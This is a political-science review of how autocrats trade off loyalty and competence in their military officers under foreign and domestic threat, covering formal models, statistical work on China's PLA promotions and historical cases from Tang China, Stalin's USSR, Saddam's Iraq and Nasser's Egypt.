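In the model, the ruler still has no reason to dismiss the general. He should keep the general and shrink the army, since competence is as useful in peace as in war. If a ruler promoted talented officers during a war and brought back his cronies afterwards, that would be evidence against the model. One could look for this pattern in the careers of Saddam Hussein's commanders after the war with Iran.

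Loyalty formed during a war may also last. According to Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, regimes founded by rebels are typically very durable. Rebel leaders have to hand control to their top commanders to win battles, and after victory both sides can trust a power-sharing deal because they have dealt with each other for years. This may overstate the effect of fighting together, because a rebel leader whose commanders betrayed him during the war would seldom have lived to found a regime. Even so, a ruler who shared power during the danger is probably in a better position when it ends than one who relied only on fear of the enemy.

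### An army that lets the ruler fall

McMahon and Slantchev's general has to fight whoever threatens the ruler, whereas the armies that Paine describes can also stand aside.

In *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*, Paine sets out the algebra of a ruler's choice between a competent army and a "personalist" one, whose officers owe their posts to their ties with him. A simplified version without coups shows the main idea.

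If the competent army stands aside, it gets v, the value of its position under the new regime. If it fights, it wins with probability p and gets s, the value it places on keeping the present ruler. If it fights and loses, it gets nothing. It therefore fights when ps is at least v. The ruler can't foresee s, which is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. The chance that the army fights is then 1 − r/p, where r is v divided by that maximum. Multiplying by p, the chance that it wins if it fights, gives the ruler's chance of survival:

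p − r

The personalist officers have no future under any other ruler, so they always fight, and the ruler's chance of surviving equals their chance of winning. He should choose the competent army only if its advantage in fighting power is greater than r. The figures below are made up.

| Uprising | Personalist army wins | Competent army wins if it fights | Ruler's survival with the competent army, r = 0.10 | Ruler's survival with the competent army, r = 0.40 |
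|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A stronger uprising moves the ruler towards the competent army only if that army would suffer from his fall. When it expects little from the next regime (r = 0.10), he should choose the personalist army against a weak uprising and the competent army against a strong one. When it expects to do well (r = 0.40), he should choose the personalist army in both cases.

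Danger also makes the competent army less loyal here, the reverse of McMahon and Slantchev's result. With r at 0.40, its chance of fighting drops from 58% against the weak uprising to 43% against the strong one, because there is less point in fighting for a ruler who will probably lose anyway. With r at 0.10, the drop is only from 89% to 86%. The ruler may still switch to the competent army when the uprising is strong, but only because his loyalists are so likely to lose then.

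Paine's full model adds the possibility of a coup back. A stronger uprising makes a coup less attractive to the army, much as a larger threat does in McMahon and Slantchev's model, but it also makes standing aside more attractive. If the army's prospects under the next regime are good enough, it prefers standing aside to plotting, and the risk that it attempts a coup falls to zero. A ruler who looked only for plotters might then feel safe, even though the army would not defend the regime against the uprising.

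Paine concludes that rulers prefer competence only in narrow circumstances. The opposing movement must be radical enough to threaten everyone at the top of the regime, so that officers can't expect to keep their posts, and strong enough that loyalists would probably lose to it. An earlier paper, *Crafting the Dictator's Military* (Paine 2019), divides threats in a similar way. It finds that the dictator strictly prefers a personalist army against a non-revolutionary threat, because such an army has so much more reason to fight that it is also better at repression in practice. A strong revolutionary threat makes him choose a professional army, and the likelihood of a coup rises.

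Whole coalitions can respond to threats as officers do. *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (Paine, 2020) argues that threats from the masses held dictatorships together in Malaysia and South Africa. South Africa's white officers and politicians presumably had little hope of keeping their position under majority rule, so they had reason to stay united whatever they thought of each other.

In Paine's extension of the model, a ruler who is nearly certain what kind of uprising to expect puts all his money into one of the two kinds of force, while an uncertain ruler may split it between them. A rich ruler loses little by splitting, because he can bring both forces close to full strength. In Paine's example, Iraq's oil money paid for the Republican Guard and for an army that grew from about 50,000 in 1968 to almost a million in 1988. After the defeat in Kuwait in 1991, retreating soldiers mutinied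 and joined uprisings that nearly toppled the regime. Guard units, who had much to lose from Saddam Hussein's fall, put down the uprisings.

These models all concern mass movements at home, but a foreign enemy could also make able officers more or less loyal, depending on what it plans to do with them. It might announce those plans to influence the officers.

### Threats that need different skills

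The models so far treat competence as a single quantity needed against every threat. *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, a working paper by Shih, Zhang and Liu, divides it into two skills. The dictator can handle one kind of crisis and his lieutenant another. Fighting off a foreign enemy, for instance, takes different abilities from finding enemies inside the regime. Anyone with the right skill can handle a mild crisis, but a severe one requires someone highly skilled. Without such a person, the regime collapses and both men lose everything.

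Nobody knows how good a new lieutenant is until he has dealt with a crisis. If he turns out to be mediocre, the dictator purges him at once, because a replacement might be better and the next crisis might be severe. If he is good, each consecutive crisis he solves gives him more followers and more control over institutions. At first the dictator can still remove him easily. Later, neither can be sure of winning a fight, but after one more success the lieutenant would certainly win. The result can be a purge, a coup, civil war or lasting peace between them, depending on how often each kind of crisis occurs.

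Peace is possible because the lieutenant may need the dictator. If the lieutenant took over, he would have to find someone else to handle the kind of crisis the dictator is good at handling, and he might choose someone incompetent. Shih and colleagues show that stability is more likely when such crises are frequent and severe, and when few other people have the dictator's skill. In one of their numerical examples, 80% of crises are of this kind, and a lieutenant with enough backing to beat 95% of his potential rivals would settle for slightly less than half of what the dictator gets. In another, only 10% of crises are of this kind and four in five of those are mild, and a lieutenant would want more than 90% of what the dictator gets.

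A foreign war should therefore affect rulers differently depending on their own skills. A ruler whose strength is party politics can't do without an able general in a war, but the war also makes that general a stronger rival. A ruler who is the best general in the country has less to fear. The war may even make his able police chief less of a threat, since the police chief couldn't fight it without him. Shih and colleagues point out that a dictator gains by making his own skill rare. They suggest this may be why Mao, Stalin and Pol Pot got rid of people with backgrounds like their own.

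They use the model to explain why Heinrich Himmler never tried to replace Hitler, even though by 1944 he controlled the secret police and a sizeable part of the German military. In their account, he lacked the charisma to mobilise the population for total war. That may be right, but in April 1945, with the war lost, Himmler secretly offered to surrender to the Western Allies, and Hitler expelled him from the Nazi party for it. The model excludes the kind of disloyalty Paine describes, in which a subordinate tries to survive his master's fall, because it assumes that a fatal crisis ruins both of them equally.

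That assumption also explains much of their finding that a dictator facing existential threats always prefers a competent lieutenant, because nobody will help bring down the regime if they can't profit from its collapse. They also disagree with McMahon and Slantchev about the remedy. They think a dictator can usually judge a crisis from several sources, and that withholding resources from a lieutenant during a crisis could be fatal, so their model gives the lieutenant all the state's resources. The dictator is instead uncertain about how competent the lieutenant is and how much backing he started with.

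### The models side by side

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether a traitor is paid, keeps his post or has to fight the same enemy himself after the ruler falls. The table leaves out Zakharov's model and Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo's model because neither gives a result for a growing external threat.

| Model | What the threat is | What competence does | Which way the choice moves |
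|---|---|---|---|
| Egorov and Sonin, 2011 | An enemy who may be strong and offers bribes | Tells a weak enemy from a strong one | Towards loyalty as the enemy grows stronger or richer; towards competence if precautions cost more |
| Egorov and Sonin, 2023 | A domestic challenger who may repress the loser | The same | Towards loyalty, and further if losing power would be worse |
| Dessein and Garicano | A rival election campaign | Raises the chance of winning | Towards loyalty in a close race and talent in a lopsided one |
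| McMahon and Slantchev | Any external threat, which outlives the ruler | Adds strength against the enemy and in a coup | Always the ablest general; a larger known threat makes it safer to arm him fully |
| Paine | An uprising or rebellion | Adds fighting power, but often comes with a future under the next regime | Towards competence if the movement is strong and threatens the whole elite; otherwise towards loyalty |
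| Shih and colleagues | Crises that need different skills | Solves one kind of crisis and builds the lieutenant's power | Always towards competence; the kind of crisis decides how safe the lieutenant is |

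## Statistical studies of appointments under foreign and domestic threat

Testing these models requires information that is rarely easy to get in autocracies: whom a ruler promoted, how able and loyal those people were, and how much danger the ruler was in at the time. One of the most detailed attempts is *How the Party Commands the Gun* (2022), a study of China's People's Liberation Army, which belongs to the Communist Party and not to the state. The political scientist Daniel Mattingly argues there that China's leaders favour loyal officers when the danger is at home and experienced ones when it is abroad.

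He reasons that almost any army can disperse unarmed protesters if its officers obey orders, but only a good one can fight the United States. He limits the argument to regimes that have already eliminated armed rebellion and whose ruling party is closely tied to the army. A ruler fighting guerrillas needs able officers even though the threat is domestic.

Domestic threats have also ended many more autocracies than foreign threats have. Mattingly cites figures from Geddes and colleagues for 1946 to 2010, in which coups caused 35% of the breakdowns of autocratic regimes, mass revolts another 25%, and foreign powers less than 5%. But losing a war makes an autocrat more likely to lose office, so a foreign threat can endanger him even without an invasion.

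### How Mattingly measured loyalty, competence and danger

Mattingly's March 2022 draft uses data on 1,231 officers and more than 10,000 appointments, taken from official biographies, Chinese media and online encyclopedias. Most of the analysis covers the 674 officers who served between 1978 and 2019 as deputy commander or deputy commissar of a military region, or in an equivalent or higher post. Commissars are the party's political officers. The main outcome is whether an officer became a full member of the party's Central Committee, a body of about 200 people that helps choose the top leadership.

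An officer counts as loyal if he once served in the same military region or district as a man who led China at some point (Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao or Xi Jinping). For example, Xi regularly met the commanders of the surrounding military region when he was governor of Fujian province. In 2000, when the province promised to halve its workforce, he pledged to spare its defence forces. Wang Jiaocheng, the region's deputy chief of staff, would have met Xi at the meetings with commanders, and Xi later gave him command of another region and a seat on the Central Committee.

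The two measures of competence are a degree from a college or military academy and combat experience since 1949. Combat experience is defined broadly to include logistical support and cases where a biography was ambiguous. Party leaders can also see how officers perform in training exercises, which outsiders can't observe.

The draft treats the party congresses of 1987 and 2012 as times of domestic threat. Student protests in 150 cities and the dismissal of the party secretary preceded the 1987 congress. Before the 2012 congress, the politician Bo Xilai campaigned openly for power and allied with the head of the security forces. For foreign threats, Mattingly searched a standard list of international crises for military confrontations with a major power. Five of China's six listed crises between 1978 and 2016 were with Vietnam, and only the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 qualified. The 1997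 congress is therefore the only case of foreign threat.

Mattingly also mentions the Tiananmen protests of 1989, the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American spy plane with a Chinese fighter in 2001. The protests came too late to explain whom the party chose at its 1987 congress, and the other two events came too late to explain its choices at the 1997 congress.

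### What changed when a threat appeared

Loyalty and competence both generally helped an officer's career. A tie to a leader raised his chance of reaching the Central Committee by 19 percentage points, a degree by 13 and combat experience by 31. Differences appear when the sample is divided by threat. The percentages below are based on the draft's regressions without control variables.

| Period | Reached the Central Committee without the trait | Reached it with the trait |
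|---|---|---|
| No domestic threat (trait: tie to a leader) | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Domestic threat (trait: tie to a leader) | 27.3% | 67.6% |
| No foreign threat (trait: combat experience) | 17.7% | 45.3% |
| Foreign threat (trait: combat experience) | 20.0% | 76.9% |

A tie added about 4 points in calm periods and 40 under domestic threat. Among the generals on the Central Committee, the share with such ties rose from 21% to 39%. A second table in the draft, which splits the officers into two groups, shows a smaller jump, from about 1 point to 27. Without control variables, the two methods should give identical results, so the draft must code either the officers or their promotions differently.

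Combat experience added 28 points in ordinary times and 57 under foreign threat. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is wide, at roughly 4 to 55 points. The 28 points were already high, so these leaders valued experience even when no major power threatened them. This is at least compatible with McMahon and Slantchev's model, in which the ruler always wants the ablest general.

The most striking figure for foreign threat is that the share of Central Committee generals with combat experience rose from 6% to 23%, but this counts only veterans of the fighting with Vietnam, most of which took place between 1979 and the late 1980s. The draft's averages imply that over a third of the generals who reached the Central Committee had been in combat somewhere since 1949. Many junior officers who fought in Vietnam would have been too young for the Central Committee in the 1980s, so the share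 of Vietnam veterans would have grown by the late 1990s even without a quarrel over Taiwan. The regressions partly address this problem, because they count all combat since 1949 and the result hardly changes when Mattingly controls for age at promotion and for the decade in which an officer reached senior rank.

A bigger problem is that the hundreds of officers faced the same few threats. The party held eight congresses between 1978 and 2019, and only the 1997 congress is labelled as facing a foreign threat. Even if threats had no effect, there would be a one-in-eight chance that combat experience helped most that year. Two congresses are labelled as facing domestic threats, and the chance that they would be the two where it helped most is one in 28. These odds are only illustrative, but they indicate the strength of the evidence better than the number of officers does.

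### The published version and two re-analyses

Mattingly's 2024 article in the *American Journal of Political Science* uses a different design. The details here come from *The asymmetric trade-off in Chinese officer promotion* (comradeS, 2026). comradeS, an AI agent, reran Mattingly's code and reproduced all 18 main coefficients. The only reviewer of its work was the AI editor of the site that posted it.

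The published dataset has 1,295 officers, and the main analysis uses 720 of them. Mattingly now follows each officer year by year and counts a tie only if it is to the sitting chairman of the Central Military Commission, the party body that controls the army. An officer who served with Xi has no tie until Xi becomes chairman. This is a better test than the draft's because it compares each officer with himself, so fixed traits such as family background can't produce the result.

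The threat periods have also changed, with domestic threat now covering 1990–93 and 2012–15, and foreign threat covering 2000–02. A tie to the chairman raised an officer's chance of promotion by 12.9 points more in years of domestic threat than in other years. Combat experience raised it by 7.4 points more in years of foreign threat than in other years.

When comradeS tested the two domestic periods separately, the extra effect of a tie was 20.3 points in 1990–93 but only 6.9 in 2012–15, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Moving both periods two years earlier eliminated the effect. comradeS concludes from this that leaders weren't promoting loyalists in advance of trouble. But the first period then becomes 1988–91, which includes the Tiananmen protests, so the test also shows how much the result depends on the exact dates.

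New leaders may install their own people whether or not anyone is protesting, which could also explain the domestic result. Jiang took over the Central Military Commission in November 1989 and Xi in November 2012, so both periods of domestic threat cover a new chairman's first years. Hu's succession in 2004 might have provided a comparison, since no such crisis surrounded it, but Mattingly thinks Jiang's lingering influence prevented Hu from promoting his own officers. With so few successions, it is very hard to separate the effect of a threat from the effect of a new chairman.

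Jetter and Swasito (2024) also reproduced Mattingly's results in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, then replaced his threat periods with measures from existing datasets. The table gives their results for domestic threat as comradeS reports them. The first row is one of Mattingly's estimates, from a different specification than the 12.9 above.

| Definition of domestic threat | Extra effect of a tie (points) | Standard error |
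|---|---|---|
| Mattingly's periods | 17.0 | 5.0 |
| Government crises | −13.2 | 9.8 |
| Demonstrations | −8.0 | 3.5 |
| Riots | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| Conflict index above its median | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Conflict index in its top quarter | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Conflict index in its top tenth | 7.3 | 5.7 |

None of the six alternative measures shows a clearly positive effect, and demonstrations show a clearly negative one. Comparing the signs of these effects is safer than comparing their sizes, because the measures may be on different scales.

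In *Response to Jetter and Swasito (2024)*, Mattingly questions the quality of the alternative data and asks whether even good data of this kind would capture what he means by a threat. He argues that coding threats requires knowledge of the case. He also calls Jetter and Swasito's points "important and well-taken" and grants that threats are hard to measure.

He is right that a count of riots would miss much of what made Bo Xilai dangerous. Timing could also matter. If leaders pack the army with loyalists in the years after a crisis, a measure that records protests in the year they happen would mark 1989 as dangerous and the following years as calm, so the loyalist promotions would seem to belong to calm years. This might explain both the negative signs and the result that disappeared when comradeS moved the dates. It would also mean that Mattingly found rulers turning to loyalists after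 surviving an emergency rather than during one.

Still, a researcher who picks the dangerous years by hand has a lot of freedom, and Mattingly's choices changed between the draft and the article. In April 1999, some 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement surrounded the leaders' compound in Beijing. Mattingly's definition excludes this because it covers only mass movements that demand major political reform, but the leadership was alarmed enough to ban Falun Gong that summer. Including 1999 would have put a domestic threat in the middle of the years the draft treats as a time of foreign threat.

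The results for foreign threat held up better in Jetter and Swasito's tests. The sign of the effect was more stable, though its size and statistical significance varied. According to comradeS, they measured threat by the military strength of China's rivals. The effect of combat experience generally stayed positive when they added the rivals' strength together, but it was negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they used only the strongest rival.

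comradeS was more sceptical about this half of the article. Moving the 2000–02 window by one year in either direction reduced the effect from 7.4 points to about 5.5, and moving it by two years reduced it to about 4. Only the original window gave a statistically significant result, and even that would not survive a correction for testing three main hypotheses at once. The agent also raised the ageing problem, because officers who had fought Vietnam in 1979 were reaching senior rank at about this time. A single three-year window can't separate the two explanations.

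The evidence on both domestic and foreign threats is weak. The domestic result is strong for the years after Tiananmen but depends on Mattingly's choice of dates. The foreign result holds under some other measures of threat, but it may instead reflect the age of a generation of veterans.

### Other evidence on appointments and purges

*Crises and Crisis Generations*, a University of Maryland dissertation on how international crises affect soldiers' role in government, finds in a statistical analysis that militaries withdraw from government faster after crises that end in defeat or stalemate. In its case study of China, the Korean War led to one wave of professionalisation immediately afterwards and another in the 1980s, when men who had been junior officers in Korea reached the top. These findings support the idea that a foreign threat favours professional soldiers, at least when the fighting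 goes badly. But a thirty-year delay makes it hard to match promotions to the danger that caused them.

In *Networks of coercion*, Jost and Mattingly (2025) used a larger Chinese dataset, tracing the postings of 34,140 officers between 1927 and 2014, to study how leaders treat politicians with military ties. Civilians with strong ties were more likely to reach the Central Committee but less likely to reach the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top, especially if they were outside the leader's network. Leaders apparently find these ties useful in a Central Committee member but dangerous in someone who could join the Standing Committee. Jost and Mattingly study the constant danger from rivals, so their result doesn't show whether a war would make a leader more willing to promote such people.

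Work on other countries mostly concerns domestic threats. Mattingly cites Hassan's research on Kenya, where presidents sent officers from their own ethnic group to regions in which they planned to coerce opponents. He also cites Scharpf and Gläßel, who found that the least capable officers joined the secret police in autocratic Argentina, partly because their prospects elsewhere were poor. This resembles Zakharov's model, in which a subordinate with no other prospects is more loyal. Both studies suggest that rulers assign repression to subordinates they can trust, but neither tests the effect of a foreign threat.

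Recent purges in China are a difficult case for the claim that foreign threats protect experienced officers. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists over 100 senior officers whom Xi has purged or may have purged since 2022. Xi has also removed Zhang Youxia, whom GIS Reports describes as one of the few Chinese generals with combat experience. Mattingly's argument predicts that Xi would keep experienced officers if he regarded a war over Taiwan as the main danger. He may have feared his own generals more, but an explanation that infers this fear from the purges can't also predict them.

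Purges may also change the risk of war. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a purge makes a leader more likely to start a war by removing people who could restrain the leader, but less likely by weakening the army. So if purges and wars coincided, a researcher would still have to work out which came first and why.

### What a career tie can mean

War on the Rocks adds that Xi had promoted many of the officers he later removed. Either they were never as loyal as their promotions suggested, or Xi stopped trusting them for reasons that don't appear in a career history.

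Corruption makes the measure even less reliable, because an officer might have bought a tie to a general. In *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, Mattingly reports that ties to top generals helped officers win promotion under Hu, when officers were paying patrons for their posts, but mattered less under Xi.

It can also count officers as loyal when their ties are to a previous leader. In the 2022 draft, a past connection to Jiang raised an officer's chance of reaching the Central Committee by 20 points while Jiang was in power and by 63 points under his successor, Hu. Many of the officers counted as loyal under Hu were therefore Jiang's associates rather than Hu's. The published version addresses this by counting only ties to the current chairman.

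A leader may also learn from a tie how capable an officer is. A leader who has sat on committees with an officer for years might promote him in a crisis because he has seen that the officer can do the job. The draft contains a rough test of this. If ties mattered mainly because they gave leaders information about ability, they should have mattered at least as much under foreign threat. But among the 98 officers in the foreign-threat group, those with ties were about 11 percentage points less likely to reach the Central Committee, while in the rest of the sample they were 19 points more likely. The first estimate is very imprecise, but the two estimates differ by a little over two standard errors, so ties in this data probably reflect loyalty to some extent.

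Every officer in the sample had also risen through an army whose commissars monitor political loyalty down to individual units. The leaders were choosing among men the party had watched for decades, so their choices are weak evidence of whether danger would make a ruler rely on a subordinate he could not check.

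## Historical cases of rulers under threat

Histories of individual rulers sometimes show what the ruler feared, which promotion records rarely do. This is especially true of histories of Iraq under Saddam Hussein, because he recorded many of his meetings with his generals.

### Fear of a coup and fear of conquest

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that a dictator builds his army to deal with whichever danger he fears most. One who mainly fears conquest promotes officers on merit, trains them hard, lets field commanders make decisions and encourages officers to share what they know. One who mainly fears a coup does the reverse. He may even hold back officers who have proved themselves in battle because, as Talmadge writes in *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016), "officers who easily win battles can also plot conspiracies".

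She expects fear of a coup to outweigh fear of invasion most of the time, even with an enemy at the border. A coup can be over in hours and gives a ruler no second chance, while most invasions leave him some time to adapt. She therefore expects reform to come late, when a war is already going badly.

Talmadge predicts which fear will dominate from the strength of the regime's institutions and whether the country has a history of coups or of conflict between government and army. Both change slowly, so they can help explain why two countries differ but not why one ruler changes course in a particular year. Explaining that requires knowing what the ruler believed. Inferring his beliefs from how he treated his army would be circular, because that treatment is what the beliefs are supposed to explain.

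The best evidence in Talmadge's *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011) comes from a comparison of North and South Vietnam, which had similar incomes, populations and colonial histories. South Vietnam's leaders faced conquest and received massive American aid, but they ran most of their army in ways that guarded against coups, and it usually fought badly. They ran the 1st Division differently, and it fought about as well as the northern units at Hue in 1968, in Laos in 1971 and against the North's offensive of 1972. This comparison within one army rules out many other explanations. However, the division was based far from Saigon, which may be why the country's leaders could safely trust it, and it did no better than the rest of the army in the final collapse of 1975.

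Most famous cases lack a comparison like this. They are also famous because something dramatic happened, and historians have little to write about a dictator who kept his cronies through a war scare that came to nothing. Famous cases can therefore show how danger led a ruler to change his mind, but not how often it does.

### A frontier general in Tang China

Rulers have good reason to fear able commanders. In the 740s the Chinese emperor Xuanzong needed generals for his frontier wars. His chief minister, Li Linfu, favoured men of foreign descent, who seemed politically harmless because they had few connections at court. One of them, An Lushan, built his reputation fighting the peoples of the north-east. By 751 he held three frontier commands and had one of the largest armies in the empire. In late 755 he used it to rebel against the emperor.

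The revolt made the court distrust its other generals too. The court executed two able commanders for retreating, then forced a third, Geshu Han, to leave a strong defensive position and attack. The rebels destroyed his army, and the emperor fled his capital. Li Linfu had chosen generals who couldn't win power through politics, but An Lushan had gained enough troops to seek it by force.

### Stalin's purge and the officers who came back

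Stalin purged his officer corps while Hitler was rearming Germany and Japan was expanding on the Soviet Union's eastern border. In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the army's leading military thinker, and seven other commanders for conspiring with Germany. Historians have found no good evidence of a plot. Over two years roughly 35,000 officers lost their posts, and the secret police shot or imprisoned many of them. Stalin also gave political commissars a share in command and kept Kliment Voroshilov, an old associate of limited military talent, in charge of defence.

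Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's deputy, later defended the purges as the removal of a possible fifth column before a war. If Stalin thought this way, the foreign threat made able officers look more dangerous to him, because it gave them someone to conspire with. Egorov and Sonin's model, in which a vizier betrays his ruler to a strong enemy, fits this fear better than McMahon and Slantchev's model of a general.

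Talmadge lists the Soviet army of 1937–41 as an example of an army organised to prevent coups. The example is awkward for her because she also expects one-party states to be among the regimes safest from coups. Stalin may have already replaced party rule with personal rule, which would reconcile the two claims, but this needs evidence other than the purge itself.

Stalin made his first corrections before Germany invaded, after an embarrassing war against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. The Soviet army won, but it took more than three months and suffered enormous losses. Stalin then replaced Voroshilov with Semyon Timoshenko, who had led the final assault, and ended the commissars' share in command. By mid-1940 about a third of the dismissed officers were back in service. They included Konstantin Rokossovsky, who had spent over two years in prison and later became one of the most successful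 Soviet commanders of the war. The purge probably wasn't the only cause of the trouble in Finland, since the army was growing so fast that it would have been short of experienced officers anyway.

When Germany invaded in June 1941, Stalin's first reaction was to tighten control. He restored the commissars' powers within weeks and executed Dmitry Pavlov, the commander of the shattered Western Front. Yet in September he released General Kirill Meretskov, whom the secret police had arrested just after the invasion, and sent him back to the front. The secret police still shot three former heads of the air force in October, as the Germans approached Moscow, and Stalin did not permanently end the commissars' share in command until October 1942.

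Talmadge dates Stalin's shift towards better practices to the period when Germany had become the greatest threat to both his rule and his country. She credits the shift and Allied aid with some improvement in how the army fought. The sequence suggests that Stalin needed both the danger and time to see which generals could win and would obey him before he trusted them.

After the Second World War, Stalin sent Georgy Zhukov, his most famous marshal, to a provincial command in Odessa, and had Alexander Novikov, the wartime head of the air force, arrested. Konstantin Rokossovsky became defence minister of Poland, which was then under Soviet control. Zhukov's treatment, unlike Novikov's, is close to what McMahon and Slantchev recommend, keeping an able general but giving him a smaller army.

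### Saddam Hussein's war with Iran

Iraq had seven military coups between 1936 and 1941, and Saddam came to power through a party that had seized power in a coup. According to Talmadge, he once compared the army to a pet tiger. Before the war he promoted lieutenant colonels straight to major general and gave them command of divisions. He limited training, had intelligence officers listen in on his commanders, and made them refer even minor decisions to Baghdad.

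Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in September 1980, hoping that its revolution had left it weak. By the summer of 1982 the Iranians had driven his army out and were attacking Iraq. He began to promote men who had fought well, including some outside the ruling Ba'ath party, and reportedly had as many as 300 senior officers executed for poor performance. But the main reforms came four years later, which suggests that the size of a foreign threat does not by itself decide how a ruler treats his officers. Saddam also faced serious danger at home, with seven assassination attempts in 1981 and 1982. In one, attackers pinned down his motorcade for hours until the army rescued him.

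Two defeats in 1986 finally persuaded Saddam. In February Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf. Iraqi commanders there may have delayed reporting their losses because they feared punishment. In May Iraqi troops seized the Iranian border town of Mehran, but Saddam refused to send more to take the heights above it because he wanted his elite units near Baghdad. When the Iranians attacked from those heights, the Iraqi general asked for air support, but his request had to go through Baghdad, and approval arrived after his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled him and probably had him executed.

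Iraqi generals blamed both defeats on Saddam's controls. In 1986 and 1987 he loosened them for the Republican Guard, which had originally protected the palace. He moved the army's best officers into it, had it practise on full-size copies of Iranian positions and let its commanders run their own battles. Yet he kept its chain of command separate from the regular army's. The stronger Guard was a greater risk to him, so he also set up a new Special Republican Guard, drawn mainly from the Guard's original members, to protect him in Baghdad.

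In April 1988 the Iraqis retook Faw in about 36 hours. They had far more troops than the Iranians and used nerve gas, so better officers don't fully explain the victory. But Iraq had also relied on enormous firepower and chemical weapons in 1986, and its counterattacks had failed, so the reforms probably made a real difference.

McMahon (2015) argues in *Protecting the State* that Saddam instead looked for competence among people who already had reason to be loyal. To enlarge the Guard, the government closed the universities and recruited their students, many of whom owed their places to connections with the regime. Saddam's cousin, Adnan Khayrallah, had overall control. Talmadge agrees that the Guard's leaders still came overwhelmingly from the Sunni minority and from the area around Saddam's home town. Her evidence and McMahon's are both consistent with Saddam promoting on merit, but from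 a restricted group.

The accounts differ more over whether Saddam had earlier given up ability for loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev think he had confused the two, and they cite a party slogan that the good military man is the good Ba'athist. An Iraqi general whom Talmadge quotes remembered a saying that a good Ba'athist was better than a good soldier. Only the general's saying implies a trade-off, with loyalty put first. In a recorded meeting in 1980, a division commander told Saddam that an officer had missed promotion only because he wasn't in the party. Everyone agreed that the officer was good, and Saddam eventually allowed the promotion. This fits the general's version better, since they all knew that the party requirement was holding back a capable officer.

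Iran's Ayatollah Khomeini went through a similar cycle in a different order. He purged the Shah's army, then recalled many of its officers when Iraq attacked. McMahon writes that he purged them again once Iran was winning and his own supporters had gained experience. In August 1986 Khomeini removed Ali Sayyad Shirazi, the regular officer who had planned the victory at Faw. Saddam Hussein responded to losing that battle by giving his professional officers more freedom, whereas Khomeini gave his less after winning it.

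### The later careers of Saddam's generals

Saddam's treatment of able officers after the war helps show whether he had trusted them only while he needed them. Talmadge writes that he ousted much of the Guard's top leadership, and quotes an Iraqi general who lamented that heroes survived the war only for Saddam to dismiss them. McMahon and Slantchev's model, however, predicts that he would keep his proven commanders. To test this, they traced the 27 men other than Saddam who held senior military posts in 1987 or 1988.

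McMahon and Slantchev's appendix, *Iraqi Senior Military Leadership from 1987/88*, lists each leader's posts. Nineteen of the leaders had kept their posts or risen further by 1990 or 1991, and two had died. Even if Saddam purged all four whom McMahon and Slantchev couldn't trace, he kept 76% of the survivors. The table uses the appendix to separate the leaders who had commanded an army corps from the ministers, staff officers and others.

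| Outcome | Had commanded an army corps | Other senior posts |
|---|---|---|
| Kept his post or rose | 8 | 11 |
| Retired | 1 | 1 |
| Died | 1 | 1 |
| Not traced | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 |

All four of the missing men had commanded a corps, and corps commanders were the officers whose ability the war had tested most directly. If Saddam purged all four, 5 of the 13 surviving corps commanders lost their posts, compared with 1 of the 12 other survivors. That is a minority, but it is a bigger problem for McMahon and Slantchev's prediction than the overall figure. The list includes the commander of the Guard but not the men who led its divisions and brigades, so Saddam could have kept most of the high command and still dismissed the heroes the general had in mind.

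The peace after the war with Iran lasted only two years. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and needed generals again. Some of the dates in the appendix are also doubtful. It lists Nizar al-Khazraji as chief of staff through 1991, but *Iraq's Top General*, a Los Angeles Times profile published during the Gulf War that year, reports that Saddam had already sacked him. His replacement, Hussein Rashid, is a good example for McMahon and Slantchev. He had shown flair as a tank commander in 1980, later expanded the Guard, and eventually ran the army.

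The evidence rules out a purge of the whole high command, but Saddam may still have removed the few generals he found most threatening. He forced Maher Abd al-Rashid, a corps commander and the father-in-law of his son Qusay, to retire after the war. Khayrallah died in a helicopter crash in 1989 that Saddam's opponents considered suspicious. Another corps commander kept serving until Saddam had him executed over an alleged coup attempt in 1998 or 1999. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of military industries, became a minister and defected to Jordan in 1995.

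### Egypt between two wars

Before 1967, Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, a close friend of President Gamal Abdel Nasser, controlled Egypt's army in practice. Amer gave posts to his followers and had little skill as a commander. Nasser tried to reduce his power in 1962 but backed down because the officers might have sided with Amer. Israel was already a dangerous enemy, but that threat didn't give Nasser enough power to replace Amer.

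On the first morning of the June 1967 war, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force. Amer then ordered a hasty retreat from Sinai that turned into a rout. The defeat led Nasser to dismiss Amer and remove hundreds of officers. He had Amer arrested that summer when Amer seemed to be planning a comeback, and Amer died in custody in September, officially by suicide. Nasser put Mohamed Fawzi, a strict professional, in charge of rebuilding the army, which drafted more educated men and repeatedly practised crossing water.

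Amer had been both the least able commander and the most dangerous to Nasser. His power came from patronage, so replacing him made Nasser safer and the army better. Nasser therefore didn't have to choose between ability and loyalty. The defeat also increased the danger from Israel at the same time as it discredited Amer, who had stood in the way of the reforms, so this case can't show which of the two changes explains them.

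Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat, still worried about his generals. In 1971 he arrested Fawzi, who had sided with Sadat's rivals, and promoted Saad el-Shazly to chief of staff over many more senior men. Shazly had brought most of his force home intact in 1967. Sadat later chose Ahmed Ismail as war minister, an officer with little following who was on bad terms with Shazly. Two men who disliked each other were unlikely to plot together, though Sadat may also have valued Ismail for accepting his plan for a limited war.

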